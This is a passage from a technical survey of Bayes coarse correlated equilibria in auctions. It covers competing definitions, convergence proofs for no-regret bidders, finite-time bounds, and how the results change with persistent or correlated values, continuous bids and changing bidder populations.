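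Other authors keep the separate inequality for each value but drop the requirement that bids come from strategies. Their equilibrium is a joint distribution of values and bids. The rule under which the bidder pays 0.4 against a weak rival and 0.5 against a strong one qualifies. Fujii suggests the name "coarse Bayesian solutions" and cites Caragiannis and co-authors (2015), who used the definition to bound welfare in generalised second-price auctions, and Jin and Lu (2023), who used it to study the best equilibria of first-price auctions.

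This set contains every BCCE, so a welfare guarantee for the whole set also covers no-regret bidders. But a bad outcome in the set may be one that independent learners could never produce.

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) also defines a BCCE as a joint distribution of values and bids. It treats conditional independence as optional but imposes it by default. Fujii's example of matching and differing bids shows that even with this condition, this definition allows patterns that no distribution over strategies can produce.

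Joint distributions are used partly for practical reasons. Bürgermeister and colleagues study gradient-based algorithms, which store bidding probabilities for each value and never handle whole strategies. A distribution over strategies also has far more entries. Ahunbay and Bichler count n^(nN) unknown probabilities for N bidders with n values and n bids each. For two bidders with 21 values and 21 bids each, that is 21^42, or about 3 × 10^55. Their computations instead use a looser problem whose size grows like n^(2N), the number of combinations of values and bids, which is 194,481 in this example. The looser problem can overstate, but never understates, how far a BCCE may be from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

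### One fixed bid under any information

*Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2024) uses the weakest comparison, in which a bidder may commit only to one fixed bid for all rounds, whatever it knows. This comparison matches external regret. Zhang mainly studies an item worth the same to every bidder and lets bidders have any information about its value, to find the lowest revenue a seller might receive.

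In Zhang's example, the common value v is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two bidders both observe it and bid v/3. When the value is 1, they bid 1/3 and each wins half the time, so each earns 1/2 · 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/6 on average. A fixed bid between 0 and 1/3 wins only when the item is worthless, so it loses money. A fixed bid of δ > 1/3 always wins and earns 1/2 − δ on average, which is less than 1/6. A fixed bid of exactly 1/3 earns zero on average, because it always wins when the item is worthless but wins only half the time when it is worth 1. No fixed bid earns more than 1/6, so the bidders' behaviour passes Zhang's test.

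It fails if the comparison is made separately for each value. When v = 1, each bidder earns 1/3, and bidding slightly more than 1/3 would earn almost 2/3. Zhang's test does not detect this because the same fixed bid would also win the item when it is worthless, and that loss cancels the gain.

Zhang notes that the two definitions nevertheless allow the same joint distributions of values and bids if the analyst can choose what the bidders know. In the v/3 example, bidder 1 sees a fair coin toss, and bidder 2 sees the same result if v = 0 and the opposite result if v = 1. Neither signal alone reveals anything about v, but a mediator who sees both can work out v and recommend v/3. A bidder who knows only its own signal then faces the same comparison as a bidder who averages over everything, so a separate test for each signal adds no further restriction. For continuous values, Zhang similarly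 splits the value's quantile into uniformly distributed pieces.

This equivalence does not extend to private values, because each bidder knows its own value and the analysis must account for that knowledge. With private values, Zhang's test would also accept the earlier bidder who overpaid every time its value was 0.4, even though the BCCE inequalities rule out that behavior. Zhang notes that bidders whose algorithms use some information related to the value fall between the two extremes.

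### Bayes correlated equilibrium

In 1993, before the work on learning, Françoise Forges defined five versions of correlated equilibrium for games with private information. They differ in what the mediator knows and what each player is told. The BCCE of Hartline and colleagues is the coarse counterpart of her agent-normal-form version.

Fujii compares these versions by the distributions of actions they allow for each profile of types. Strategic-form correlated equilibria lie inside both the agent-normal-form correlated equilibria and the communication equilibria, in which players report their types to the mediator and may lie. Both of these sets lie inside the set of Bayesian solutions, where the mediator already knows everyone's type. The largest of the five sets allows the mediator to know more than all the players together.

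The Bayes correlated equilibrium of Bergemann and Morris (2016) also has an informed mediator. With private values, the mediator may know the whole value profile. Each bidder hears a recommended bid and may choose any other bid instead, based on the recommendation and its own information.

Ahunbay and Bichler observe that, in general, neither the set of Bayes correlated equilibria nor the set of BCCE contains the other, and the small auction above shows why. The mixture of quiet and competitive profiles is a BCCE but not a Bayes correlated equilibrium, because a bidder with value 1 who is recommended a bid of 0 knows that its rival will also bid 0, and would rather bid 0.4. Bidding 0.4 against a weak rival and 0.5 against a strong one is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing a recommended bid, but it is not a BCCE because the bid depends on the rival's value.

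Bürgermeister and colleagues, by contrast, state that every Bayes correlated equilibrium is a BCCE. The two claims are consistent because Bürgermeister and colleagues apply the same rules about what bids may depend on to both concepts. The concepts then differ only in the comparisons they make, and switching to a fixed bid is one of the ways to change a recommendation.

| Definition | What the distribution covers | What a bidder compares with | Relation to BCCE |
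|---|---|---|---|
| BCCE | Strategies | A fixed bid, separately for each value | The same set |
| Strategic-form coarse correlated equilibrium | Strategies | A fixed strategy, averaged over values | Contains every BCCE |
| Coarse Bayesian solution | Values and bids | A fixed bid, separately for each value | Contains every BCCE |
| Zhang's definition, applied to private values | Values and bids | One fixed bid for all values | Contains every BCCE |
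| Bayes correlated equilibrium | Values and bids | Any change of bid after hearing the recommendation | Neither contains the other |

### Committing before hearing the recommendation

Fujii considers BCCE an unnatural concept for a game with a mediator, because a bidder who has heard its recommendation must follow it even when another bid would clearly earn more. In the agent normal form, the mediator must also know all the values in order to tell each bidder only the bid for its actual value. But a mediator with that knowledge could make each recommendation depend on the whole value profile, so there would be no reason to restrict the mediator to strategies.

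Ahunbay and Bichler reply that learning bidders have no mediator. Any correlation between their strategies comes from the learning process, for instance when their bids cycle together. This explains the two features that look odd with a mediator. The distribution is over strategies because bidders do not see each other's values, and the comparison is with fixed bids because the regret condition measures performance against them.

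For example, if two programs in the small auction both use the quiet strategy in every fourth round and the competitive strategy in the others, the record of play is exactly σ, though nobody recommended anything. Each program has no regret at either value.

The reply justifies BCCE as a description of past play, but it gives the bidders no reason to keep playing the same way. A bidder could look back at the rounds in which it had value 1 and bid 0, and find that a bid of 0.4 would have earned 0.1 more in each. Swap regret includes this missed gain because it compares each bid with a replacement in all the rounds where the bidder used that bid. An algorithm that keeps swap regret small at every value could not go on playing the quiet strategy in a quarter of all rounds.

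## Why play converges, and how fast

If every bidder's per-type regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the set of BCCE. With fixed values, the proof took one line, because a bidder's average regret was the amount by which its worst CCE inequality failed. With private values, the two quantities differ because regret adds up gains at the values bidders drew, while a BCCE inequality averages over all the values they might have drawn. The proof therefore has to show that random variation in the draws averages out, even though bidders' later bids depend on earlier draws.

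### The theorem

Hartline and colleagues prove the theorem for a repeated version of the agent normal form, in which bidder i is a population with one member for each value in V_i. Round t has three steps:

1. Every member of every population picks a bid. The bids of population i together form a strategy s_i^t.
2. Nature draws one member from each population, independently of the other populations and of everything that has happened so far. The draws form the value profile v^t.
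3. The members that nature drew take part in the auction with the bids they picked.

Nature draws each member of a population with equal probability, but several members can share a value, so the model covers any value distribution whose probabilities are rational numbers.

A bidder submits a bid only for the value it has, but its program has a rule for every possible value before the round starts. If the rule is random, the program could draw its bids for all values in advance without changing what happens. The record of play therefore also includes the bids for the other values, which were never submitted.

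Let D^T be the empirical distribution of the pairs (s^t, v^t) over the first T rounds. The following theorem is Lemma 10 in the paper.

*Suppose every member of every population has vanishing regret. Then, with probability one, every limit of a convergent subsequence of D^1, D^2, … is a product distribution σ × F, where σ is a BCCE of the auction.*

So in the limit, values follow F whichever strategies the bidders use, and the distribution of strategies is a BCCE. The strategy part of D^T, written σ^T, is the empirical distribution of play. Because there are finitely many strategy profiles, the compactness argument for fixed values also applies here, and the distance between σ^T and the BCCE set shrinks to zero. As before, σ^T need not settle on a single BCCE.

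Convergence is guaranteed only with probability one because bidders could, in principle, draw the same values in every round. Hartline and colleagues stress that the result holds for almost every actual history, not just on average over histories.

### The proof

Choose a bidder i, a value w and a fixed bid a. Define the gain from a, when the strategies are s and the values are v, as

r(s, v) = u_i(a, s_-i(v_-i); w) − u_i(s(v); w) if v_i = w, and 0 otherwise.

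Per-type regret is the total gain from the best fixed bid, so the total gain from a can't be larger:

(1/T) Σ_t r(s^t, v^t) ≤ R_i(T; w)/T.

By assumption, the right-hand side is at most zero in the limit.

Next, group the rounds by strategy profile. Let N_s be the number of rounds in which the bidders used profile s, and N_{s,v} the number of those rounds in which the values were v. The left-hand side is then equal to

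Σ_s (N_s/T) Σ_v (N_{s,v}/N_s) r(s, v).

The first fraction is the share of rounds with profile s, and the second is the share of those rounds in which v came up. If the second fraction were F(v), the expression would be the expected gain under σ^T.

The rounds in a group are not a random selection, because bidders choose their strategies in response to past values. They might, for instance, use s only after a run of high values. But they settle on s^t before nature draws v^t, and past draws contain no information about the next one. For a given s and v, consider the running total

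M_T = Σ_{t: s^t = s} ( 1{v^t = v} − F(v) ),

where 1{v^t = v} is 1 if the values in round t were v and 0 otherwise. Given everything that happened before the draw, including the choice of s^t, the expected change in this total is always zero. A process with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can decide when to bet based on past results, but this does not make the game favourable. Likewise, bidders can decide when to use s, but they cannot make v come up more often when they do. By the law of large numbers for martingales with bounded steps, M_T/N_s goes to zero with probability one if N_s grows without limit. Hence N_{s,v}/N_s approaches F(v).

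Hartline and colleagues describe the values in each group as independent samples from F and cite standard results. The martingale argument shows explicitly why this works for learners who react to past values.

If a profile s occurs only finitely often, its value frequencies need not approach F. But its contribution still vanishes in the limit, because N_s/T goes to zero and gains are bounded.

Finally, take a subsequence along which σ^T converges to some σ. The inequality becomes

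Σ_s σ(s) Σ_v F(v) r(s, v) ≤ 0.

Dividing by the probability of value w gives

E( u_i(a, s_-i(v_-i); v_i) | v_i = w ) ≤ E( u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i = w ),

which is the BCCE inequality for bidder i, value w and bid a. There are finitely many strategy profiles, value profiles and bids, so all the inequalities hold at once with probability one.

The proof is much shorter if bidders learn from expected payoffs. Suppose that after each round bidder i sees what every bid would earn on average at every value, given the strategies its rivals have just used. Let g(s) = Σ_v F(v) r(s, v) be the expected gain from a, and measure regret with expected gains as well. Then

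E_σ^T( g(s) ) = (1/T) Σ_t g(s^t) ≤ (average regret at value w),

so the regret bound is also a bound on the violation of the BCCE inequality, exactly as with fixed values. Fujii uses this kind of feedback. In his procedures, the players tell one another their randomised strategies in every round and calculate the expected payoffs from F. That is a reasonable way to compute an equilibrium, but competing bidders would hardly do it.

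### Sixteen rounds of play

The earlier auction, with values 1 and 0.4 and bids 0, 0.4 and 0.5, shows what can go wrong when the record is too short for the frequencies to settle. Both bidders always bid 0 under the quiet profile. Under the competitive profile, they bid 0.5 when their value is 1 and 0 when it is 0.4.

If two programs alternate between the profiles, each profile is played in half the rounds, which is more than the 3/7 that a BCCE allows for the quiet profile. A bidder with value 1 then earns 0.4375 on average but could earn 0.45 by always bidding 0.4.

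Bidder 1 had value 1 in eight of the first sixteen rounds. The table shows what a bid of 0.4 would have gained in those eight rounds, averaging over ties.

| Profile | Rival's value | Gain from bidding 0.4 | Rounds in the record | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Quiet | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive | 1 | −0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| Competitive | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |

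The total gain would be 0.10 with the expected numbers of rounds, but it is −0.25 in this record because the rival had value 1 in one more round than expected under the competitive profile. Bidder 1 has no regret at value 1, since a fixed bid of 0.5 would have earned the same as its actual bids and a fixed bid of 0 would have earned less. Neither bidder has any regret at either value if the other eight rounds are spread evenly over the remaining combinations, but the record of strategies is still not a BCCE.

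One lucky draw can hide the gain over sixteen rounds. But if the programs keep alternating for 16,000 rounds, the expected total gain is 100, with a standard deviation of about 12. By then they would almost certainly have clear regret at value 1, so programs that satisfy the no-regret condition cannot keep using this mixture.

### The original finite-time bound

Hartline and colleagues also give a bound for a finite number of rounds, stated in terms of welfare. Suppose that from round T_0 onwards, every bidder's regret at every value is at most ε/n, averaged over the rounds in which that value came up. Then for large enough T, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

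average welfare ≥ λ/max(1, μ) · E(OPT) − δ − με,

where E(OPT) is the highest achievable expected welfare, and λ and μ are constants that depend on the auction format. The term με comes from the bidders' remaining regret, and δ allows for luck in the draws. "Large enough" involves a second threshold,

T* = 54 n³ |Σ| |V|² H³ ln(2/ρ) / δ³,

where |Σ| is the number of strategy profiles, |V| the number of value profiles and H the largest possible value.

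The theorem as printed requires T to be at least min(T_0, T*), but the argument needs max(T_0, T*). The guarantee depends on both low regret, which the bidders may not have reached before T_0, and value frequencies close to F, which may not hold before T*.

The number of strategy profiles makes T* enormous. With two bidders, ten values and eleven bids each, there are 11^20 profiles, or about 7 × 10^20. For H = 1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05,

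T* = 54 · 8 · (6.7 × 10^20) · 100² · 3.69 / 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10^31.

At one auction per millisecond, T* auctions would take over 10^20 years. This figure is too low, because the proof uses the probability that the frequency of a single value profile is inaccurate, but it needs the frequencies of all profiles to be accurate at once. Correcting this multiplies T* by about 15.

The bound is so large because the proof groups rounds by profile and bounds the error in each group separately. A profile is negligible only if its share of rounds is below about 2.5 × 10^−23. Every other profile must occur in enough rounds for the value frequencies within its group to be close to F.

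### A bound without the exponential factor

The BCCE inequalities involve only averages over all rounds, so frequencies need not be accurate within every group, and the martingale argument applies directly to those averages. Hartline and colleagues do not give the following bound, but its proof needs only standard tools.

As before, choose a bidder, a value w and a bid a, and compare the expected gain g(s^t) with the actual gain r(s^t, v^t). Given everything that happened before nature drew the values, the expected difference is zero, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. If payoffs span a range of h, the actual gain lies between −h and h. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale with bounded steps is likely to stray, then gives

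Pr( (1/T) Σ_t ( g(s^t) − r(s^t, v^t) ) ≥ x ) ≤ exp( −T x² / (2h²) ).

There is one such inequality for each combination of bidder, value and bid, and so m = Σ_i |V_i| |A_i| in total. The chance that any of them fails is at most m times the right-hand side. Setting this equal to ρ and solving for x shows that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, every combination satisfies

E_σ^T( g(s) ) ≤ R_i(T; w)/T + h √( 2 ln(m/ρ) / T ).

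The left-hand side is the per-round violation of a BCCE inequality. The first term on the right is regret, and the second is chance variation. Both shrink like 1/√T if the bidders use multiplicative weights with full information. The number of strategy profiles no longer appears in the bound, and the numbers of values and bids affect the second term only through a logarithm.

In the example, m = 2 · 10 · 11 = 220. If nobody bids above its value, h = 1, and the luck term falls to 0.1 after

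T = 2 ln(220/0.05) / 0.1² ≈ 1,680 rounds.

This measures violations per round, so it can understate large violations at rare values. If the ten values are equally likely, a violation of 0.1 per round could mean a gain of 1 each time a particular value comes up. To limit the error due to chance to 0.1 per appearance, the per-round term must be 0.01, which takes about 168,000 rounds by the same formula. Freedman's inequality, a refinement that also uses the variance of each step, reduces this to about 17,400, because a value that comes up in a tenth of rounds adds little variance in the others.

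The same method gives a welfare bound directly comparable to T*. The welfare proof compares each bidder with only one alternative strategy, so it needs one martingale instead of 220. In a first-price auction, where μ = 1, the relevant quantity in each round is the sum of the two bidders' payoffs from their alternative strategies plus the seller's revenue. It lies between 0 and 3, so an error of 0.1 requires 9 ln(1/0.05)/(2 · 0.1²), or about 1,350 rounds.

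| Guarantee, with failure probability 0.05 | Rounds needed to limit luck to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Welfare, by the original bound | 1.1 × 10^31 |
| Welfare, by a single martingale | 1,350 |
| All BCCE inequalities, per round | 1,680 |
| All BCCE inequalities, per appearance of a value | 17,400 |

The bidders also need time to learn. With eleven bids and full information, the multiplicative-weights bound falls to 0.1 per appearance after about 960 appearances of each value, or 9,600 rounds. So after 17,400 rounds, which take about 17 seconds at one auction per millisecond, the violations are at most about 0.2 per appearance, and typically less.

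The faster bound proves less than the theorem because, unlike Lemma 10, it does not show that the strategies and values in the record become independent. This can take an extremely long time if the bidders randomise over many strategies. In a million rounds, they can use at most a million of the 7 × 10^20 strategy profiles, and most of those only once. A strategy profile used once appears in the record with only one value profile, which is a very poor approximation of F. The BCCE inequalities can still hold almost exactly, because errors from different strategy profiles cancel.

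Since the BCCE inequalities are linear, the distance from σ^T to the set of exact BCCE is at most a constant times the largest violation. The constant depends on the auction and may be large, so σ^T may not be close to an exact BCCE even when the violation is small. It is usually safer to work out the welfare or revenue possible in approximate equilibria than to assume that an exact one is nearby.

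### Learning times that do not depend on the number of values

*The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) studies how many iterations learners need in any finite Bayesian game. It distinguishes ex ante approximate equilibrium, where a player can gain at most ε by deviating, on average over its types, from every-type approximate equilibrium, where that bound holds for each type, however rare. For auctions, the every-type version corresponds to measuring violations per appearance.

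Earlier methods treated each strategy as a single choice, so their bound on the number of iterations grows in proportion to the number of values. Peng and Rubinstein instead run a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each value and bound its regret separately. Each copy reaches regret ε after about 4 ln K/ε² iterations, where K is the number of bids. With eleven bids and ε = 0.1, this is about 960 iterations, regardless of the number of values.

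Each iteration, however, updates every copy of a bidder, using the expected payoff of every bid at that copy's value against the rivals' current strategies. In an auction, a bidder has only one value, so without cross-learning the result updates only one copy. With ten equally likely values, 960 iterations therefore correspond to about 9,600 auctions. Peng and Rubinstein suggest estimating the expected payoffs by sampling from the rivals' strategies and from F, but bidders normally know neither.

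Their main result is for a stricter target, the strategic-form correlated equilibrium, in which players cannot gain even by changing a strategy after hearing it recommended. They reach an every-type approximation in (ln K/ε²)^O(1/ε) iterations, again regardless of the number of values.

The algorithm runs 1/ε learners in parallel and follows each with equal probability. With H = ln K/ε², learner ℓ updates every H^(ℓ−1) iterations and restarts every H^ℓ iterations. Its strategy stays the same between updates, so any replacement for that strategy can earn no more than the best fixed bid at each value over that stretch. Learner ℓ earns nearly as much as the best fixed bid at each value over each stretch of H^ℓ iterations, which is how long learner ℓ + 1 waits between updates. When we add up the gains from replacement over all the learners, each learner's possible earnings after replacement cancel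 against the actual earnings of the learner before it. Only the first learner's possible earnings and the last learner's actual earnings remain, and together they contribute at most ε per iteration.

Every such equilibrium is also an approximate BCCE, since ignoring the recommendation and always bidding the same amount at a given value is one way to deviate from it. But finding a BCCE this way is slow. With eleven bids and ε = 0.1, the algorithm takes about 240^10, or 6 × 10^23, iterations, and the proof guarantees only that the error is at most 3ε = 0.3.

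The number of iterations needed can be independent of the number of values because each player moves only once. Peng and Rubinstein consider extensive-form games, in which players may move several times and learn new information between moves. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of PPAD, they show that no learning process with polynomial-time steps can guarantee even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in fewer than 2^((log N)^(1−o(1))) iterations, where N is the number of decision points. This bound grows faster than any power of log N. It does not apply to sealed-bid auctions, because each bidder moves only once in each auction.

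### Every equilibrium can be a limit

The theorem guarantees that no-regret play approaches the BCCE set. For finite games with fixed payoffs, *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves that for every CCE, there are no-regret algorithms whose record of play converges to it. In these games, then, no-regret play does not always end up in some smaller part of the CCE set.

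The proof generalises the scheduled bidding of Kolumbus and Nisan. As in their construction, players switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if anyone departs from the schedule. Suppose all the probabilities in the CCE are multiples of 1/c. The players repeatedly go through a list of c action profiles, in which each profile appears in proportion to its probability in the CCE. If everyone follows the list, the CCE inequalities ensure that no player has positive regret after a complete cycle, and an unfinished cycle adds only a bounded amount. The record of play then converges to the chosen CCE. The switch keeps a player's regret small against opponents who don't follow the list.

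*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with explicit rates for two firms that repeatedly set prices, where the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. With k possible prices and a known number of rounds T, the list has about √T entries, so it can approximate any probabilities, including irrational ones. If both firms follow it, regret is of order k²√T.

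Monnot and Piliouras also show that no-regret algorithms can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the no-regret condition itself does not prevent it. Their players try every action profile, communicate their payoffs through their choice of actions, compute an equilibrium and then play it. Each player uses statistical tests to check that the others are doing the same, and temporarily switches to a no-regret algorithm when a test fails. The preparation takes exponentially long, so the result does not contradict the earlier doubts about whether practical learners find Nash equilibria.

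With private values, a simple list no longer works, because bidders can't always see when a rival departs from it. For example, the list might tell a rival to bid 0.5 when its value is 1 and 0 when its value is 0.4. If the rival bids 0.5 at both values, the others can't detect this from any single bid, because the list allows a bid of 0.5 and they don't know the rival's value.

The result carries over if each bidder monitors its own regret instead of its rivals' strategies. Suppose the highest rival bid is public after each auction, so that every bidder can calculate its regret. Take a BCCE σ whose probabilities are multiples of 1/c, and list c strategy profiles, each appearing in proportion to its probability. Time is divided into blocks, with 2^m rounds in block m, and every bidder follows the list from the beginning in each block. If a bidder's regret within the block at any value exceeds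 h(c + m√(2^m)), that bidder runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each value until the block ends.

This rule satisfies the per-type condition against any rivals, because regret in block m is of order m√(2^m), which becomes negligible compared with the block's 2^m rounds. If all bidders use the rule, the BCCE inequalities ensure that expected regret never exceeds hc, the most that an unfinished cycle can add. A bidder then abandons the list only if chance adds more than hm√(2^m) to regret. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability of this in block m is at most e^(−m²/2) for each combination of bidder, value and bid. These probabilities have a finite sum over all blocks, so with probability one, bidders abandon the list in only finitely many blocks. After the last of these blocks, everyone follows the list, and the record of play converges to σ.

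With private values too, every limit of no-regret play is therefore a BCCE, and no-regret algorithms can reach every BCCE with rational probabilities. Ahunbay and Bichler rely on this link when they ask whether learners must approach the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If some BCCE stay far from that equilibrium no matter how fine the grid of values and bids becomes, then some no-regret sequences of play never come close to it, and the no-regret condition alone can't guarantee convergence.

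Ordinary learning algorithms won't necessarily reach any given BCCE. Maiti and colleagues note that their own high-price equilibrium shows that the no-regret condition allows high prices, but that predicting what a given algorithm will do requires assumptions about how it explores and updates. In one of their simulations, prices depended on how fast the two firms learned relative to each other. Both firms were no-swap-regret learners that set prices up to 1 for ten million rounds, and one firm's costs were so high that it could never make a profit. The most common selling price was around 0.8 when both firms learned at the same rate, about 0.7 when the low-cost firm learned faster, and about 0.9 when the high-cost firm did.

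## The conditions the theorem needs

The convergence proof requires the difference between actual and expected gains to average out and regret to be low at every value. Both conditions can fail in real markets, where values may persist across rounds, bidders may leave or run out of money, and regret may stay high. Some of these failures change the limit, while others only require a different proof.

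### Values that persist from round to round

The proof assumes that past draws of bidders' values contain no information about the next draw. This assumption often fails, since an advertiser with a profitable product today will probably have one tomorrow.

The earlier auction has two bidders, possible values 1 and 0.4, and allowed bids 0, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose each bidder's value now stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9, independently of the other bidder's value. Over time, the four combinations of values are still equally common. Both bids become public after each round. A bidder with value 0.4 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 bids 0.4 if its rival bid 0 in the previous round, and 0.5 otherwise. Only bidders with value 1 bid more than 0, so the rival's previous bid reveals its previous value, which is usually also its current value.

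The table shows a bidder's average payoff at value 1, first in actual play and then in a hypothetical auction with new values drawn independently of the recorded strategies.

| Bid at value 1 | Actual play | Values drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|
| The bidder's own bids | 0.420 | 0.406 |
| Always 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.438 |

In actual play, the bidder earns more than any fixed bid would, and at value 0.4 it can't improve on bidding 0. Both bidders therefore satisfy the per-type condition. But the BCCE inequalities use the right-hand column, where always bidding 0.5 would earn 0.031 more than the bidder's own bids. The record of strategies is therefore not a BCCE and does not approach one. The argument fails at the step where value frequencies approach F within each group of rounds, because when a bidder is prepared to bid 0.5, its rival has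 value 1 in 90% of rounds instead of 50%.

A weaker result holds however nature chooses the values. It uses a record of each round's values and submitted bids instead of whole strategies. By definition, the average gain from switching to a fixed bid at a given value is at most the average per-type regret. Every limit of this record is therefore a coarse Bayesian solution, the wider kind of equilibrium in which bids may depend on rivals' values. Hartline and colleagues warn that their welfare guarantee relies on conditional independence and does not seem to extend to this wider set. They add that convergence to the smaller set is unnecessary for auctions with semi-smoothness, a stronger property that Caragiannis and co-authors used for generalised second-price auctions.

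One remedy is to treat the public history as part of the situation and apply the theorem to each situation separately. This works in the example because, given the previous round's bids, the current values have a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on anything earlier. Bidders must then have no regret for each combination of value and situation, and the two bidders here meet this stricter condition. For instance, if a bidder had value 1 in the previous round and its rival had value 0.4, a bid of 0.4 earns 0.54 on average, compared with 0.475 for a bid of 0.5 and 0.45 for a bid of 0. Each bid is a best reply given what the bidder knows, so play in each situation is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of that round's auction. The theorem's conclusion fails only because it refers to an auction in which bidders know nothing about one another's current values.

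Ordinary learning algorithms may also react too slowly to track their rivals. With eleven bids and a million rounds, multiplicative weights uses a learning rate of about 0.0015, so the probability of any bid changes by at most about 3% in twenty rounds. In that time, the correlation between a bidder's old and new values falls to 0.8^20, or about 1%. The strategies barely change while the values go through all their combinations many times. If all bidders learn this way and their learning rates go to zero, the difference between actual and expected gains still averages to zero, and the record approaches the BCCE set. This argument does not apply to the bidders in the example, because they change strategy completely after a single bid.

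Ahunbay and Bichler rule out any such link between values and strategies by assuming either that bidders' feedback does not depend on rivals' realised values or that nature draws new values independently in every round.

### Values correlated across bidders

Hartline and colleagues assume that bidders' values are independent of one another, but their convergence proof never uses this assumption. The martingale argument works for any joint distribution F. The only change is that the BCCE inequality for value w must average over rivals' values given that v_i = w. If rivals tend to have high values when the bidder does, this average gives their high values more weight when w is high.

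Fujii confirms this for a stricter form of regret. He allows any joint distribution of types and proves that if players have small swap regret at every type, their play approaches the correlated equilibria of the agent normal form, all of which are also BCCE. His players learn from expected payoffs conditional on their own type, so correlated types require no change. Their payoffs may also depend on other players' types, so the convergence result doesn't need private values either, provided that bidders learn what they actually earned. For example, it would cover bidders for an oil field who each have their own estimate of how much oil it contains.

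Independence between bidders' values matters for the welfare guarantee. The proof gives a bidder with value v_i an alternative strategy: the bidder draws an imaginary set of rivals' values from F and bids as if they were real. To add up the payoffs, the proof replaces v_i with an imaginary value w_i drawn from the same distribution. This leaves the expected payoff unchanged only if v_i is independent of the rivals' real values.

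Suppose two bidders always have the same value, either 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the rival bids 0.5 at value 1 and 0 at value 0.4. A bidder with value 1 who bids 0.4 always loses. After the replacement, a bidder with imaginary value 1 meets a rival with real value 0.4 half the time. The proof would then count an average gain of 0.3 from bidding 0.4, even though that bid always loses when the bidder's real value is 1.

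Fujii also assumes independent types for his own welfare bounds. He cites a result by Roughgarden that covers correlated types when the alternative strategy depends only on a player's own type, since the player then doesn't need to imagine the other players' types. Bidding half one's value is such a strategy in a single-item first-price auction, so some welfare guarantee holds in that auction under any correlation.

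### Infinitely many values or bids

A reviewer of Hartline and colleagues' paper doubted the last step of the convergence proof, which takes a limit of averages while both the weights and the quantities being averaged are still changing. Hartline and colleagues replied that the average is a sum over finitely many strategy profiles, so it converges if every term does. This argument fails with infinitely many bids, and the conclusion can then be false even when values never change.

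Suppose a first-price auction allows any bid, bidder 1 has value 1, and bidder 2 has value 0.5. Bidder 2 always bids 0.5, and bidder 1 bids 0.5 + 0.1/t in round t. Bidder 1 always wins, and its average payoff approaches 0.5, which is more than any fixed bid would earn. Bidder 2 earns nothing, but it would have to pay more than its value to win. Neither has any regret in the limit. The record of play converges to both bidders bidding exactly 0.5, where they tie. Bidder 1 then earns only 0.25 on average but could earn almost 0.5 by bidding slightly more, so the limit is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. This can't happen on a finite grid, because two different bids cannot get arbitrarily close.

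The problem arises only in the limit, and the inequalities still hold approximately for a finite number of rounds. Suppose we round each bid up to the next point on a grid with spacing δ. The rounded bid wins at least as often and costs at most δ more, so if no grid bid offers a large gain, no other bid does either. The earlier finite-time bound therefore applies to continuous bids, with an extra term of δ and a number of comparisons that depends on the grid. For two bidders with ten values each, limiting the effect of chance to 0.1 per round takes about 1,680 rounds with eleven bids and about 2,120 with a grid of δ = 0.01.

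The regret condition must change when values are continuous. If no value ever comes up twice, the best fixed bid for each value is the best bid for a single round, and no learner can match it. A bidder can instead measure regret over ranges of values, such as 0.50 to 0.55. Within such a range, the gain from switching to another bid varies by at most 0.05, because a bidder wins at most one item per round. Narrower ranges reduce this variation, but each range then comes up less often, so the bidder takes longer to learn how to bid in it.

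Ahunbay and Bichler connect auctions on a grid to continuous auctions by treating a strategy on the grid as a step function in the continuous auction. A BCCE on a fine grid is then an approximate BCCE of the continuous auction, whether or not the grid points are evenly spaced. They have to restrict the strategies, partly because a BCCE of the continuous auction is a distribution over functions, and some functions are too irregular to average. In an all-pay auction where a value is below v with probability v^α, they show that a bidder who learns by playing against copies of itself on a grid with spacing 1/n ends up within about 1/n^min(α, 1) of the equilibrium strategies, ignoring logarithms. Their first-price results need stronger conditions on the value distribution or the strategies.

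### Bidders who come and go

The fixed populations in Hartline and colleagues' model do not allow for bidders who leave for good or newcomers unlike anyone before them.

When rivals are replaced over time, the best single fixed bid is a poor standard for judging a bidder. Suppose a bidder with value 1 can bid in tenths. Its rival bids 0.15 for 600,000 rounds, and then a new rival bids 0.75 for 400,000 rounds. Bidding 0.2 in every round earns 480,000, more than any other fixed bid, while bidding 0.8 in every round earns 200,000. A bidder who always bids 0.2 therefore has no external regret, even though it wins nothing in the last 400,000 rounds and could earn 0.2 in each by bidding 0.8.

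Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, use adaptive regret, which compares the bidder with the best fixed bid over every interval of rounds. Over the last 400,000 rounds, this bidder's adaptive regret is 80,000. Some algorithms keep the figure low on all intervals at once by giving less weight to old results. One of them, AdaNormalHedge, has expected regret of at most

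C √( (τ_2 − τ_1) ln(K τ_2) )

from round τ_1 up to round τ_2, where K is the number of bids, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and C is a constant below 2.

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each player leaves after each round with probability p, and an adversary chooses the replacement's type. Players therefore stay for 1/p rounds on average. The model can also describe a fixed set of players whose values rarely change, an extreme form of persistence. The results concern welfare and do not establish convergence to the BCCE set, which would be hard to define because the model has no fixed distribution F.

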